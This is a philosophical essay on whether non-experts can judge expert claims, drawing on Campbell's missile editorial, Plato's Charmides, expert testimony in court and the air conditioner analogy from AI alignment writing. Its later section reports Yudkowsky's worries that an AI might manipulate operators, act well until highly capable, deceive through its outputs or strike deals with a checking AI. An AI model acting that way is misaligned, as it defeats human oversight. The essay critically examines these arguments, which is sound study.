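# Judging Knowledge Beyond One's Own: What the Analogies Show

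## What the analogies claim

Judging knowledge beyond one's own is a problem in epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and the grounds for belief. It arises when a person has to decide whether to accept a claim, use a product or follow an adviser without knowing the field. Patients face it when they choose between treatments, jurors when they listen to a ballistics expert, and town councils when they pick a design for a bridge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats such decisions as a pressing practical matter because people in a specialised society constantly have to rely on supposed experts. He leaves open how far the difficulty leads to scepticism. Many people are less cautious and argue by analogy that nobody can assess what lies beyond their own knowledge.

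In a typical analogy, an engineer receives a machine that works by a science he never learned. John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, described such a case in a 1948 editorial, which the blog post *No Copying Allowed* (2014) reproduces. In about 1920, a small aircraft flies over an American army air base. Observers track it for about a minute and report a speed of 950 to 1,000 miles per hour. It comes down in a cornfield, ninety percent intact, but investigators make almost no progress in understanding it.

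The aircraft is a guided missile from the 1940s. Its engine is a ramjet (Campbell uses the older word "athodyd"), a tube open at both ends that burns fuel in the air its speed forces into it. This kind of ramjet does not start below 250 miles per hour, and in Campbell's telling nothing on Earth could go that fast in 1920. So the engineers fill the tanks, get a hot fire, put it out, and report that the tube cannot be the engine. The physicists find empty silver-plated rectangular pipes, which are waveguides for very high radio frequencies, and cannot make sense of them. They also find radioactive cobalt, although the cobalt they know is not radioactive. Almost all anyone learns from the wreck is how to make small resistors out of clay and graphite.

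Campbell wanted to show that engineers cannot copy a device that is too far ahead of them. People usually draw a broader conclusion from cases like his, that someone without the science cannot judge the machine at all. They draw the same conclusion from Plato's question whether a layman can tell a doctor from a pretender, and from imagining someone in the tenth century being shown the plans of an air conditioner. The broader conclusion needs its own argument, because someone who cannot copy a machine may still be able to judge it. Campbell's engineers also fail because he wrote them that way, though his technical reasons are specific enough to argue with.

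### The argument in steps

In this argument, the evaluator is the person who must judge a claim, a product or an expert. The underlying knowledge is the knowledge that explains why the claim is true or the product works.

1. The evaluator lacks the underlying knowledge.
2. The merit of the thing depends on that knowledge.
3. Judging the merit of the thing requires having that knowledge.
4. So the evaluator cannot judge the merit of the thing.

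The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3 alone, but step 2 makes step 3 look obvious. The thrust of a ramjet depends on what air does when it enters a tube at high speed, but it doesn't follow that anyone who judges the ramjet must know what air does. A loaf rises because yeast ferments sugar, yet people told good bread from bad for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. The designer of the ramjet needed the science, but whether the judge needs it too is the point in dispute.

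The argument therefore depends on step 3, which we can call the knowledge requirement, and nothing else in the argument supports it. People defend the requirement by analogy, offering the engineer as a case in which it plainly holds and then extending it to jurors, patients and councils.

A person could get around step 1 by learning the field. Goldman rules this out by assuming that time, cost, ability or some other limit keeps his novices from becoming experts before they have to judge. His novices either have no opinions in the field or do not trust their opinions enough to use them in settling a dispute between experts. This is the right case to consider, since nobody disputes that a person can judge medicine after seven years of medical school.

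"Cannot judge" in step 4 also covers both reaching no verdict and reaching a wrong one. Campbell's investigators reach no verdict on most of the electronics and put the reports away, but they reach a confident, false verdict on the engine. An evaluator who knows when to abstain is much better off than one who rejects a working engine because it looks unlike any he has studied.

### What the evaluator has to go on

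How plausible the knowledge requirement is depends on what the evaluator can examine. A town council judging a bridge may have only the drawing. It must then work out whether the bridge would stand, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some knowledge of structural mechanics. If the bridge has already been open for ten years, anyone can see that it carries the lorries that cross it every day, although ten years without a major flood reveal little about whether it would survive a once-in-a-century flood. The council may instead be able to look into the designer's reputation and earlier bridges. Or it may have a line-by-line load calculation, which a clerk who could never have designed the bridge might still be able to check for errors.

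An evaluator may have to judge a blueprint (a design), a running machine (its results in use), a maker (the person behind it) or a proof (an argument that someone can check step by step). Arguments on this subject often start with one of these and end with another. Campbell's missile was a running machine for only one minute. Once it lay in the cornfield, nobody at the base could start it, so the engineers could study its structure but not its performance, much like people reading a blueprint.

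These differences reflect a distinction between direct evaluation, which judges a claim or a design on its content, and indirect evaluation, which judges it by signs that can be read without understanding the content, such as results, a record of past answers, or agreement among experts. Goldman draws a narrower version of the distinction for arguments. A listener has direct justification for a conclusion when he is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they support it. He has indirect justification when he infers from the way someone argues that this person probably knows more. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never answers hers, a novice who can't assess any of the points may still take this as a sign of her greater expertise, though Goldman calls the sign non-conclusive.

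He also divides an expert's statements into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them, at once or later. A novice may not understand an esoteric statement, or may understand it and still have no way of assessing it. Suppose the bridge designer tells the council that lateral-torsional buckling governs the main girders. Most councillors will not know what she means. If she says that the clay under the north pier will settle by four centimetres, they will understand her but cannot tell whether she is right. If she says that her previous bridge is still open to traffic, they can check by visiting it.

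For direct evaluation of esoteric statements, the knowledge requirement is close to true by definition, because "esoteric" means that the novice has no access to the truth of the matter. Its defenders also need it to hold for indirect evaluation, where it is a substantive claim. The philosopher John Hardwig comes close to making that claim. On Goldman's account, Hardwig holds that a layperson who relies on an expert necessarily does so blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, though he may still gain knowledge that way. Goldman grants that the layperson usually lacks those reasons, but answers that he can have other reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. Goldman claims only that this is possible, not that novices always have such reasons or come by them easily. That is enough to deny the requirement in its universal form, but it leaves open how often novices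 have such reasons.

### Which verdict, and from whom

"Judge" can also mean different things. The council may want to know whether a claim is true (for example, that the bridge will carry forty tonnes), which of two designs is better, or whether a design is good enough to act on.

Comparing two things is usually easier than judging whether a claim is true. Goldman asks both whether a novice can justifiably accept one expert's view outright and whether he can justifiably give it more credence than a rival's. A novice may be able to do the second but not the first. A comparison can also mislead, since the better of two designs may still fall down and two experts who disagree may both be wrong. Campbell's observers were able to make a comparison within a minute. By his figures, the aircraft was flying nearly four times as fast as any of their own could, and they could tell this without a theory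 of ramjets.

Whether something is good enough to act on depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Suppose that acting brings a gain $g$ if the thing is sound and a loss $l$ if it is not, and that holding back brings neither. Acting is then worthwhile on average when the probability $p$ that the thing is sound satisfies

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

The evaluator needs to be more than 50 percent sure if the loss is the same size as the gain, and more than 99.9 percent sure if the loss is 999 times the gain. A novice with modest evidence from indirect signs may therefore be able to choose a plumber but not to approve a dam, because the dam carries a much larger possible loss relative to the gain, not because he knows less about concrete than about pipes.

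The source's honesty also matters. Sperber et al. (2010) argue that the major problem with what other people tell us is their interests and honesty, not their competence. That ranking suits everyday talk, where speakers mostly know what they are talking about, but a novice facing a self-declared expert can assume neither competence nor honesty. An honest designer may make a mistake anywhere, including in the arithmetic that the council's clerk can check, while a dishonest one who knows what the clerk can check will keep the arithmetic correct and hide the fault in the soil survey.

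The four steps of the argument concern only ignorance, not deception. The missile example fits this, since nobody built the missile to fool the engineers and the Signal Corps markings on its parts were genuine. The quack, however, both lacks the knowledge and pretends to have it. If the quack example seems more convincing than the missile, his pretence may be part of the reason, but it doesn't support the knowledge requirement.

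### How far an analogy can support the requirement

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold among different things, whether or not the things themselves resemble one another. A juror can therefore be compared to an engineer without resembling one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. If a familiar case, the source, resembles a second case, the target, in certain respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, and the engineer example fits this layout easily.

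| | Source: engineer and missile | Target: juror and statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The engineer does not know how ramjets work | The juror does not know statistics |
| Similarity | Whether the tube can drive the missile depends on ramjet physics | Whether the conclusion holds depends on statistics |
| Difference | Nobody is there to explain or object | A second expert may object, and lawyers ask questions |
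| Inference | The engineer could not judge the engine | The juror cannot judge the testimony |

Counting similarities does not show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical properties have no bearing on whether things gather. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical inferences from bad ones, and deciding which similarities are relevant requires knowledge of the particular case.

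Hesse answered by examining the relations within each column as well as between columns. She required a causal connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred feature, and she rejected an analogy if features essential to the source were known to be missing from the target. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that lightning too would be attracted by points. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and that one, but the inference was still reasonable. The philosopher Paul Bartha requires only a clear connection of some kind in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference that would prevent the same connection from holding in the target.

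Franklin had a long list of observed properties to support his analogy. The defender of the knowledge requirement has only a few cases, some of them invented, so the argument depends heavily on why the evaluator fails in each. Campbell's engineers lacked the science to understand the engine, but they also could not run it, because the missile was meant for launch from a bomber flying at 400 miles per hour. If the air base had such a bomber, the engineers could fuel the missile, drop it and watch it fly. They would soon see that their report that the tube cannot be the engine was wrong, even if they knew no more science than before. The missing test was therefore the decisive feature on this point, and a target case in which the evaluator can run the test differs from the source in that feature.

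A detail in the same editorial favours the other side. Campbell remarks that the group was lucky there was no atomic warhead aboard. If there had been, its physicists would have found two lumps of inexplicable metal, and he thinks they would certainly have killed themselves by bringing the lumps too close together. Someone who knew the physics would have known not to run that test. The knowledge requirement looks much stronger for things whose failures are sudden and final than for things an evaluator can try out at little risk.

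*By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran's review of Bartha's book of the same name, describes arguments from analogy as much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and says that people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definitive. According to the encyclopedia, people often use them only to show that an idea deserves consideration. The missile analogy shows this for the knowledge requirement, but it cannot show that the requirement holds for every evaluator and every kind of merit. A single clear case of a novice judging well, such as the bread example, refutes a claim that broad. A defender can still make a narrower claim, perhaps limited to blueprints, dishonest sources, or decisions where an error is fatal.

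Adding more examples doesn't help much either. Textbook guidelines say that several analogies for the same conclusion strengthen an argument, but the missile, the air conditioner and the quack support the same conclusion only if the evaluator fails for the same reason in each case. The missile would not start, the air conditioner's plans rely on physics unknown to a tenth-century reader, and the quack has something to hide. Because of these differences, a faster bomber would have rescued Campbell's engineers but would not help the quack's patient.

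## The argument that only an expert can recognise an expert

Unlike the missile and air conditioner examples, the quack example comes with a worked-out argument. In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1927), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. He is discussing temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense, with Critias, who defines it as a "science of science", meaning knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself and the lack of it. A person with this knowledge could supposedly examine anyone and find out what that person knows.

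Socrates says that if we could tell who knew what, we would hand each task to someone who understood it, and households and cities would run without error. He grants for the sake of argument that a science of science may exist, then asks what someone who had it could find out.

### From health and disease to the doctor

1. Each science differs from the others by its subject. Medicine deals with health and disease, and politics deals with justice.
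2. A person knows health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's art.
3. So someone who has only the science of science can tell that a man knows something, but not what he knows.
4. To find out whether the man is a doctor, an examiner must consider him in cases of health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
5. Nobody can pursue either question without the medical art.
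6. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and in general craftsmen can recognise only their fellow craftsmen.

Step 3 is a generous concession to Critias. If an examiner can't tell a true statement about fever from a false one, it is hard to see how he could know that the speaker has any knowledge at all.

Before reaching step 4, Socrates also argues that the examiner cannot ask the doctor about medicine. He reasons that medicine is a science and Critias has reserved knowledge of the sciences for the temperate person, so the doctor knows about health and disease but nothing about medicine. Actual doctors do know about medicine. They can say how they trained, what their methods can't treat and which colleague to ask instead, and a patient can use some of those answers.

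Step 4 requires the examiner to inquire into health and disease and not into "foreign things", which rules out asking where the man studied or whether other doctors consult him. Steps 1 to 3 do not support this restriction, because they concern what makes someone a doctor, and the signs that someone is a doctor may be quite different. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, but a shopkeeper who has never seen the printing works checks the watermark. Such checks can fail, and forgers and quacks work hard to make them fail, but checking is still much better than guessing.

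Step 5 applies the knowledge requirement to medicine. This is plausible for what the doctor says, since most patients cannot judge a remark about bile, but less plausible for what he does, because a patient with a dislocated shoulder can tell whether the arm moves again.

Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, draws another reply to this step from Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle considers the view that only doctors should assess doctors, and answers that the master of the art, the ordinary practitioner and the person with a general education in medicine all have medical knowledge, at different levels. On Lane's reading, someone at any of these levels can judge even the most expert doctor, much as a gymnastics judge can score athletes who are better than she ever was. Lane also mentions the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability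 to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about the field and follow others who do, without being able to contribute to it.

If Aristotle is right, step 5 requires too much knowledge. But Lane accepts that his judges need some medical training, so his reply allows more people to assess a doctor while still excluding novices.

### Whether the argument proves too much

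People who are not doctors do seem to find competent ones, so an argument that implies this is impossible has presumably gone wrong somewhere. Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)*, a chapter of a commentary on the dialogue, avoids this objection by narrowing the conclusion. On her reading, Socrates is asking who can tell doctors from charlatans in an expert, scientific manner, and he has no interest in the ordinary, haphazard ways in which people do it.

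The claim that only an expert can judge expertise *expertly* rescues the argument, but it is close to a truism. It is also much less useful to anyone who wants to apply the argument to patients and jurors. A patient wants a good chance of getting a real doctor, and doesn't need a science of telling doctors apart.

A defender of the stronger conclusion could instead question how well patients choose. Today patients mostly pick from people already examined by medical schools and licensing boards, where doctors do much of the examining. So doctors recognise other doctors, as Plato said they would, and patients only have to check for a licence. The defender could add that patients in earlier centuries sought out physicians who bled them for fevers.

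The history of bloodletting is also a problem for Plato. The physicians who practised it recognised one another, just as astrologers can tell a trained astrologer from an amateur. Mutual recognition shows that people share a training, but it is a sign of knowledge only if the training imparts knowledge. Plato's claim that doctors can pick out doctors therefore assumes that their medicine is sound, which is part of what a patient wants to find out.

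### What questioning can expose

The argument also undermines Socrates' own practice. In Plato's *Apology* he says that he lacks knowledge, yet he has spent much of his life testing people who claim to have it. If only an expert can test an expert, he was not qualified to test them. Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, thinks that Plato set up this conflict as a challenge to the reader, who is supposed to work out what is wrong with the model of knowledge behind the refutation in *Charmides*. Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, a dissertation at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that Socrates is an expert in recognising experts, and that the dialogues contain a decision procedure for doing so. This comes close to giving Socrates the general skill that he denies to Critias.

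Lane, adapting LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997), lists several tests that Socrates uses: whether a supposed expert's arguments stand up, whether experts agree with and recognise one another, whether they succeed, and whether they can teach what they know. A novice can at least partly apply the first test by asking questions.

Tsouna explains in *The Epilogue (175a9–176d5)* why this might work. Socrates does not need expertise in the subject, because he only asks questions and the argument rests on premises that the other person has accepted. He does need to know how to conduct an inquiry and recognise a contradiction or an absurdity.

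Suppose a self-styled physician says that bleeding helps every patient with a fever, but later says that it never helps a weak patient. When the questioner asks whether a weak patient can have a fever, the physician says yes. It follows that bleeding both helps and does not help such a patient. The questioner still knows nothing about bleeding, but he knows that at least one of the three answers is false. Lane calls it "a good bet" that someone who can't still defend an account after such a contradiction is no expert.

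The contradiction doesn't show which answer is false. McCoy's *Philosophy, Elenchus, and Charmides' Definitions of Sophrosune* discusses a related gap in the work of Gregory Vlastos, an influential interpreter of Socrates. On Vlastos's reading, Socrates often treats the refutation of a claim as proof of its opposite, although logically it isn't. So the questioner may have good reason to distrust the physician and still not know whether he should be bled.

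A pretender who never contradicts himself will pass this test. He might blame every illness on an imbalance in a fluid that nobody can measure, and answer each question in keeping with that theory. Like the events in a good novel, his answers fit together without being true. An honest expert with a coherent but mistaken theory will also pass.

A novice cannot recognise some contradictions. If a physician says that a patient has hepatomegaly and later says that the patient's liver is of normal size, a questioner will notice the contradiction only if he knows that hepatomegaly means an enlarged liver. He can ask what the word means, but then he relies on the physician for the definition that would expose the contradiction, and a dishonest physician may give a false one.

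Real experts can also fail when questioned. A bonesetter may set bones superbly but become confused when she tries to define what she is doing. Questioning is a better test of intellectual experts, whose expertise lies mainly in what they know, than of skill experts such as violinists. Goldman draws this distinction but admits that the boundary is blurred.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often each sort of person passes. Let $\pi$ be the share of real doctors among the candidates, $a$ the chance that a real doctor gets through the questioning without a contradiction, and $b$ the chance that a pretender does. Then

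$$P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi) b}.$$

Suppose half the candidates are real doctors, and 90 percent of the doctors and 40 percent of the pretenders pass. A candidate who passes then has about a 69 percent chance of being a doctor, and one who fails has about a 14 percent chance. If the pretenders learn to pass every time, a pass slightly lowers the chance that a candidate is a doctor, from 50 to 47 percent, because some doctors still fail. A novice who uses this test therefore needs some idea of how well the pretenders have prepared.

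Near the end of the argument in *Charmides*, Socrates suggests a more modest use for the science of science. It would help someone examine other people more reliably, but only in subjects he has learned himself. This fits the liver case, where a questioner who knew some medicine would catch a contradiction that an equally sharp questioner without that knowledge would miss.

### Blind reliance that still gives knowledge

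Most patients take their doctors' word without ever questioning them in this way. In papers published in 1985 and 1991, Hardwig argued that such reliance is blind and can still give knowledge. These two claims need not contradict each other, though they seem to.

Suppose two patients have the same infection. A competent doctor tells the first that a certain drug will cure it, because she knows it will. A quack, who picked the drug at random, tells the second the same thing. Both patients believe what they hear, and neither could defend the belief. If knowledge can pass from a speaker who has it to a listener who trusts her, the first patient now knows that the drug will work. The second does not, even though the quack happened to pick the right drug. The patients differ only in whom they listened to, and neither can tell whether that person knew.

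So Hardwig can say both that the first patient knows and that his trust is blind. Goldman finds "a skepticism of sorts" in this, because "blind" seems to imply that the patient has no rational justification for trusting the doctor, whether or not he gains knowledge. Hardwig's view explains how a patient can learn from a good doctor, but it gives him little help in choosing one, so whether he finds one is a matter of luck.

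Other philosophers argue that listeners are entitled to trust speakers by default. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents to him as true, provided he understands it and has no stronger reason against it. Richard Foley defends a similar view. Goldman replies that this default is useless when two experts contradict each other, since it favours both equally.

He also gives an example that counts against complete blindness. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, and someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. Perhaps you are justified in believing him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You no longer have reason to believe him, and you can recognise this without knowing anything about cars. You can therefore rely on an expert without knowing the expert's reasons and still respond to evidence about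 the expert. Hardwig may have left room for this, since Goldman notes that the 1991 paper first calls trust "at least partially blind" and drops the qualification only later.

### Two experts in front of a jury

In court, the default fails in the way Goldman describes, because each side usually brings its own expert. In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a federal judge, asked how jurors can judge between two statements when both rest on experience foreign to their own. A court calls experts because the jurors lack the competence to judge the matter themselves, and then asks the same jurors to decide which expert is right. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the expert's role a paradox and say that judges face the same difficulty, because they must protect jurors from misleading testimony but may not recognise it themselves.

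Hand's question doesn't distinguish between two things that jurors might be unable to do, which are answering a technical question themselves and judging between experts who disagree about it. Jurors who could never work out how a poison acts may still follow one toxicologist when she shows that the other tested the wrong sample. This example doesn't show how often expert disputes depend on a point so easy to understand.

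In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, Brewer (1998) imagines that two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and neither can convince the other. Someone then gathers about twelve people who are not mathematicians, has each group address them, and lets them decide. Nobody who cared about the truth would choose this procedure, and Brewer finds the practice of American courts disturbingly close to it.

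1. To choose between competing scientific experts without being epistemically arbitrary (that is, with good grounds for thinking the chosen one right), a person must understand the aims and methods of science.
2. Non-expert judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour.
3. Choices made on those grounds are epistemically arbitrary.
4. Verdicts that lean heavily on such choices are therefore often arbitrary too, and the law should not count them as justified.

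Brewer calls the norm behind the last step "intellectual due process". Under this norm, a court's reasoning must not be arbitrary when it applies the law to someone.

Step 1 requires less than Plato did, since his examiner must know medicine itself. Brewer's juror must understand only how science works, which is much like the science of science that Socrates found so unhelpful. That understanding would sometimes help. A juror who knows why experiments need control groups can notice that a study had none, but she can't use that knowledge to judge whether a toxicologist misread a chart.

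Step 2 is a claim about most judges and juries, but individual jurors will differ. A nurse on the jury may understand much of a dispute about drug doses.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Brewer considers four ways a non-expert might choose between experts. Second-guessing the science fails for the reason Hand gave. General rules of evidence, such as the rule against contradiction, can eliminate a careless witness but cannot help a non-expert choose between two coherent ones. Demeanour is a poor guide because people can practise it. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* discusses a passage in Plato's *Gorgias* where Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, boasts that an orator will be more persuasive than a doctor. Credentials lead to a regress, since a juror who wants to know which credentials matter needs another expert to tell her, and then a reason to trust that expert.

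These weaknesses are real, but a weak sign can still be informative. Suppose the expert with better credentials is right in six disputes out of ten. A jury that follows credentials would then do better than one that tossed a coin. That could be enough to decide an American civil case if nothing else were in doubt, because the claim only has to be more likely true than not. It would fall far short of the standard for a criminal conviction.

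Brewer can reply that the jurors don't know the figure is six in ten, and that a method they cannot vouch for is arbitrary for them even if it happens to work. They would then be like the patient with the good doctor, who has a reliable source but can't show that it is reliable. This may not matter much to the patient, who wants to get well. A court also owes the losing side its reasons, so Brewer's stricter standard has more force there. But this doesn't show that jurors can never meet the standard. A juror who learns that one expert never examined the samples has a good reason to prefer the other, and she can state it. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, an article on the same problem, describes sceptics who do say "never", but Brewer says only that verdicts are "often" arbitrary.

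Jurors who cannot tell which expert is right do not have to choose between them. If the two seem equally credible and nothing else settles the matter, the side with the burden of proof loses, under a rule known before the trial. The verdict may still be wrong, but the jurors do not have to pretend to have settled a question in toxicology. This only works when they notice that they cannot judge the question themselves. Saks (2023) counts false and misleading testimony by forensic scientists among the major causes of wrongful conviction.

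## The argument from machines built on unknown science

In the air conditioner analogy, the evaluator lives in a century when nobody has the underlying knowledge, whereas when two toxicologists disagree in court, at least one person in the room probably understands the poison. The analogy appears in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). The entry describes people in the eleventh century trying to cool their house. They would understand a plan to bring cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running it or explaining it, they would not recognise it as a smart solution. Other versions use the tenth or thirteenth century, but the argument is the same.

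An air conditioner moves heat out of a house by changing the pressure of a fluid called refrigerant. A compressor squeezes refrigerant vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors. The vapour flows through a coil outside, gives up heat and condenses into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a second coil indoors, where the pressure is much lower. At that pressure it boils below room temperature, taking heat from the indoor air that a fan blows across the coil. The vapour then returns to the compressor.

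People in the eleventh century already cooled water by evaporation, using porous jars that let some of it seep through the clay. But they did not know that a fluid's boiling point depends on its pressure, which lets a pump make the same fluid boil indoors and condense outdoors repeatedly. Without knowing that, a sensible observer would see in the sketch a closed loop of pipe with nothing cold in it and one part that makes things hot, and might well expect it to warm the house.

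Arbital distinguishes this from a more familiar kind of unpredictability. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well as it does, so a weaker player can't foresee its moves. But even a beginner who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. The air conditioner is a harder case because the observers don't recognise the solution even when they see it. Arbital calls an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. By this definition, the twenty-first century is strongly uncontainable for the eleventh.

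### From the air conditioner to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a conclusion of this kind about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly any intellectual task. He argues that somebody will have to use an AGI for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, it cannot work to let the AI propose the act and have people check the proposal before they carry it out.

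1. If people cannot already carry out the act, the AI must have worked out something about the world that they don't know.
2. So people cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results of what it proposes.
3. So "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once somebody has checked it.

Step 2 doesn't always follow from step 1. If a stranger tells you the combination of a safe, you can check it by turning the dial, even though he knew something you didn't. The step works better if you need the unknown fact to see why the plan would succeed, as with the link between pressure and boiling point, and you aren't allowed to test the plan by trying it.

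"All the results" is also a demanding standard. Nobody works out all the results of building a bridge, and the town council only needs good reason to think that none of them will be disastrous. For a plan that changes the whole world, meeting this weaker standard may be nearly as hard, so it doesn't solve the checker's problem. But the air conditioner example doesn't bear on the weaker standard, because the people in the eleventh century fail to see that the machine has a good effect, whereas Yudkowsky is mostly worried that people will fail to see a bad one.

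He himself uses the air conditioner to make a narrower point. He writes that it is "magic" to someone in the thirteenth century because it exploits laws of physics that person doesn't know. He compares those laws to the workings of the human mind, which people still understand poorly and which produces oddities such as optical illusions and hypnosis. An AI might therefore manipulate its operators by a method they wouldn't understand even if they saw it laid out. He grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe.

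The analogy therefore applies better in some fields than in others. A modern chemist can reject any recipe for turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever its author, because chemists know which changes such reagents can make. An eleventh-century alchemist could not have done that. Today's evaluators are in the chemist's position on some subjects and the alchemist's on others, perhaps including their own minds. Someone who applies the analogy to a new case has to argue separately that the case depends on rules we haven't discovered, because the air conditioner example doesn't establish that.

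### What the example rules out

Arbital states the conditions openly: nobody runs the air conditioner, and nobody explains how it works. The observers have a blueprint and nothing else.

Suppose someone brings a working machine and a generator to power it. Within a few minutes, the people in the house feel cold air coming out. They know no more about pressure than before, yet they can now judge correctly that the machine cools the air. Like the bread example, this case contradicts the knowledge requirement.

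Suppose instead that a visitor explains the machine without anyone running it. He lets the people compress air in a hand pump and feel the barrel grow warm. He puts a drop of alcohol on their skin, and they feel it chill as it evaporates. After an afternoon, the sketch begins to make sense to them. This is consistent with the knowledge requirement, because the people have acquired some of the underlying knowledge. But the case also shows that they had lacked only a handful of facts, which a patient visitor could supply. An explanation helps only someone who can follow it, so it would not help a chimpanzee looking at the same sketch.

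Once either is allowed, the general conclusion holds only for people who have just a design and lack the facts it relies on. They cannot tell from the design that it will work. This matters to anyone who has to decide about something before it exists, as an investor reading the plans for a new type of reactor may have to.

People can't judge everything about a machine by seeing that it works, either. From about 1930, many refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons as the refrigerant. Their owners could feel that the food was cold, but they couldn't tell from this that the gas would damage the ozone layer once it escaped. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a warning about this in 1974, after people had used these refrigerators for decades.

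Yudkowsky answers "just run it" by arguing that some outputs cannot be tried safely. He says people can learn a great deal from weaker AI systems, which will not kill anyone if they go wrong. But once a system is dangerous enough, a serious mistake leaves nobody alive to learn from it. He calls this the problem of the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would eventually find out which ideas work.

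This is a good answer, but it adds a premise to the argument. The conclusion about AI now requires both that people don't understand the output and that a bad output would do damage they can't undo. The air conditioner illustrates only the first premise, because the people in the eleventh century risk only a little wasted time by switching it on. Campbell's atomic warhead is a better example of something too dangerous to try.

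An evaluator might also test a small version before the large one. Yudkowsky replies that some problems may appear only at high levels of capability, and that an AI might deliberately behave well until then. Whether he is right depends on facts about AI systems. The air conditioner analogy doesn't support him, because a small air conditioner works in much the same way as a large one.

He concedes that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible to solve in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he doesn't think the necessary knowledge is beyond human understanding. We lack a source that both has it and can be relied on to tell us the truth, which makes his argument here as much about honesty as about unknown science. The AI itself might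 have the knowledge, but he warns that it could choose its outputs to deceive us. He doesn't trust a second AI to check the first either, because the two might strike a deal.

### A flaw that buyers can live with

All this suggests that an evaluator who can safely run a machine is in a fairly strong position. The alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged that idea in 2022 with the example of the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable unit with a single hose. He thought it had a serious flaw that buyers failed to notice even while using it. The disagreement that followed led him to plan a test, and *Preregistration* (Wentworth, 2022) set out the test and the predictions in advance.

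A portable air conditioner sits inside the room and expels heat through a window. A two-hose unit draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it, and blows it back out through the other, so indoor and outdoor air never mix. A single-hose unit takes all its air from the room and splits it into two streams. It pumps heat from one stream into the other, blows the cooled stream back into the room, and sends the hot stream out the window.

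As the machine blows air out of the window, the pressure in the room drops slightly, and warm air from outside seeps in through gaps around doors and windows. The buyer feels a cold breeze from the front of the machine and doesn't realise that it also draws in warm air elsewhere. Wentworth accepted that a single-hose unit still cools the room, but claimed that it is "stupidly inefficient" and that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they recognised the problem.

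Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, and on Wentworth's account the single-hose unit is partly like that. His own purchase fits this account fairly well. He bought a single-hose unit in 2019 without knowing they existed, and was very confused to find only one hose in the box. He knew enough physics to see the flaw immediately, but this didn't help him in the shop because he hadn't thought to check how many hoses the unit had.

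People who relied on experts could miss the flaw too. The United States Department of Energy requires an efficiency rating for these machines that accounts for the incoming air. But according to *Preregistration*, 80 percent of the weight in that rating goes to a test in which the outdoor air is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than the indoor air. The product review site Wirecutter tested one machine with one hose and with two and found little difference, but it measured the temperature only within six feet of the unit, where the flaw would be hardest to see.

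Alignment researchers cared about this because some of them hope to make AI safe by releasing systems, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This approach only works for problems that somebody notices. Wentworth argued that if buyers can own a machine for years without noticing a basic flaw, AI developers may also overlook the flaws that matter most.

### Working out the lost cooling

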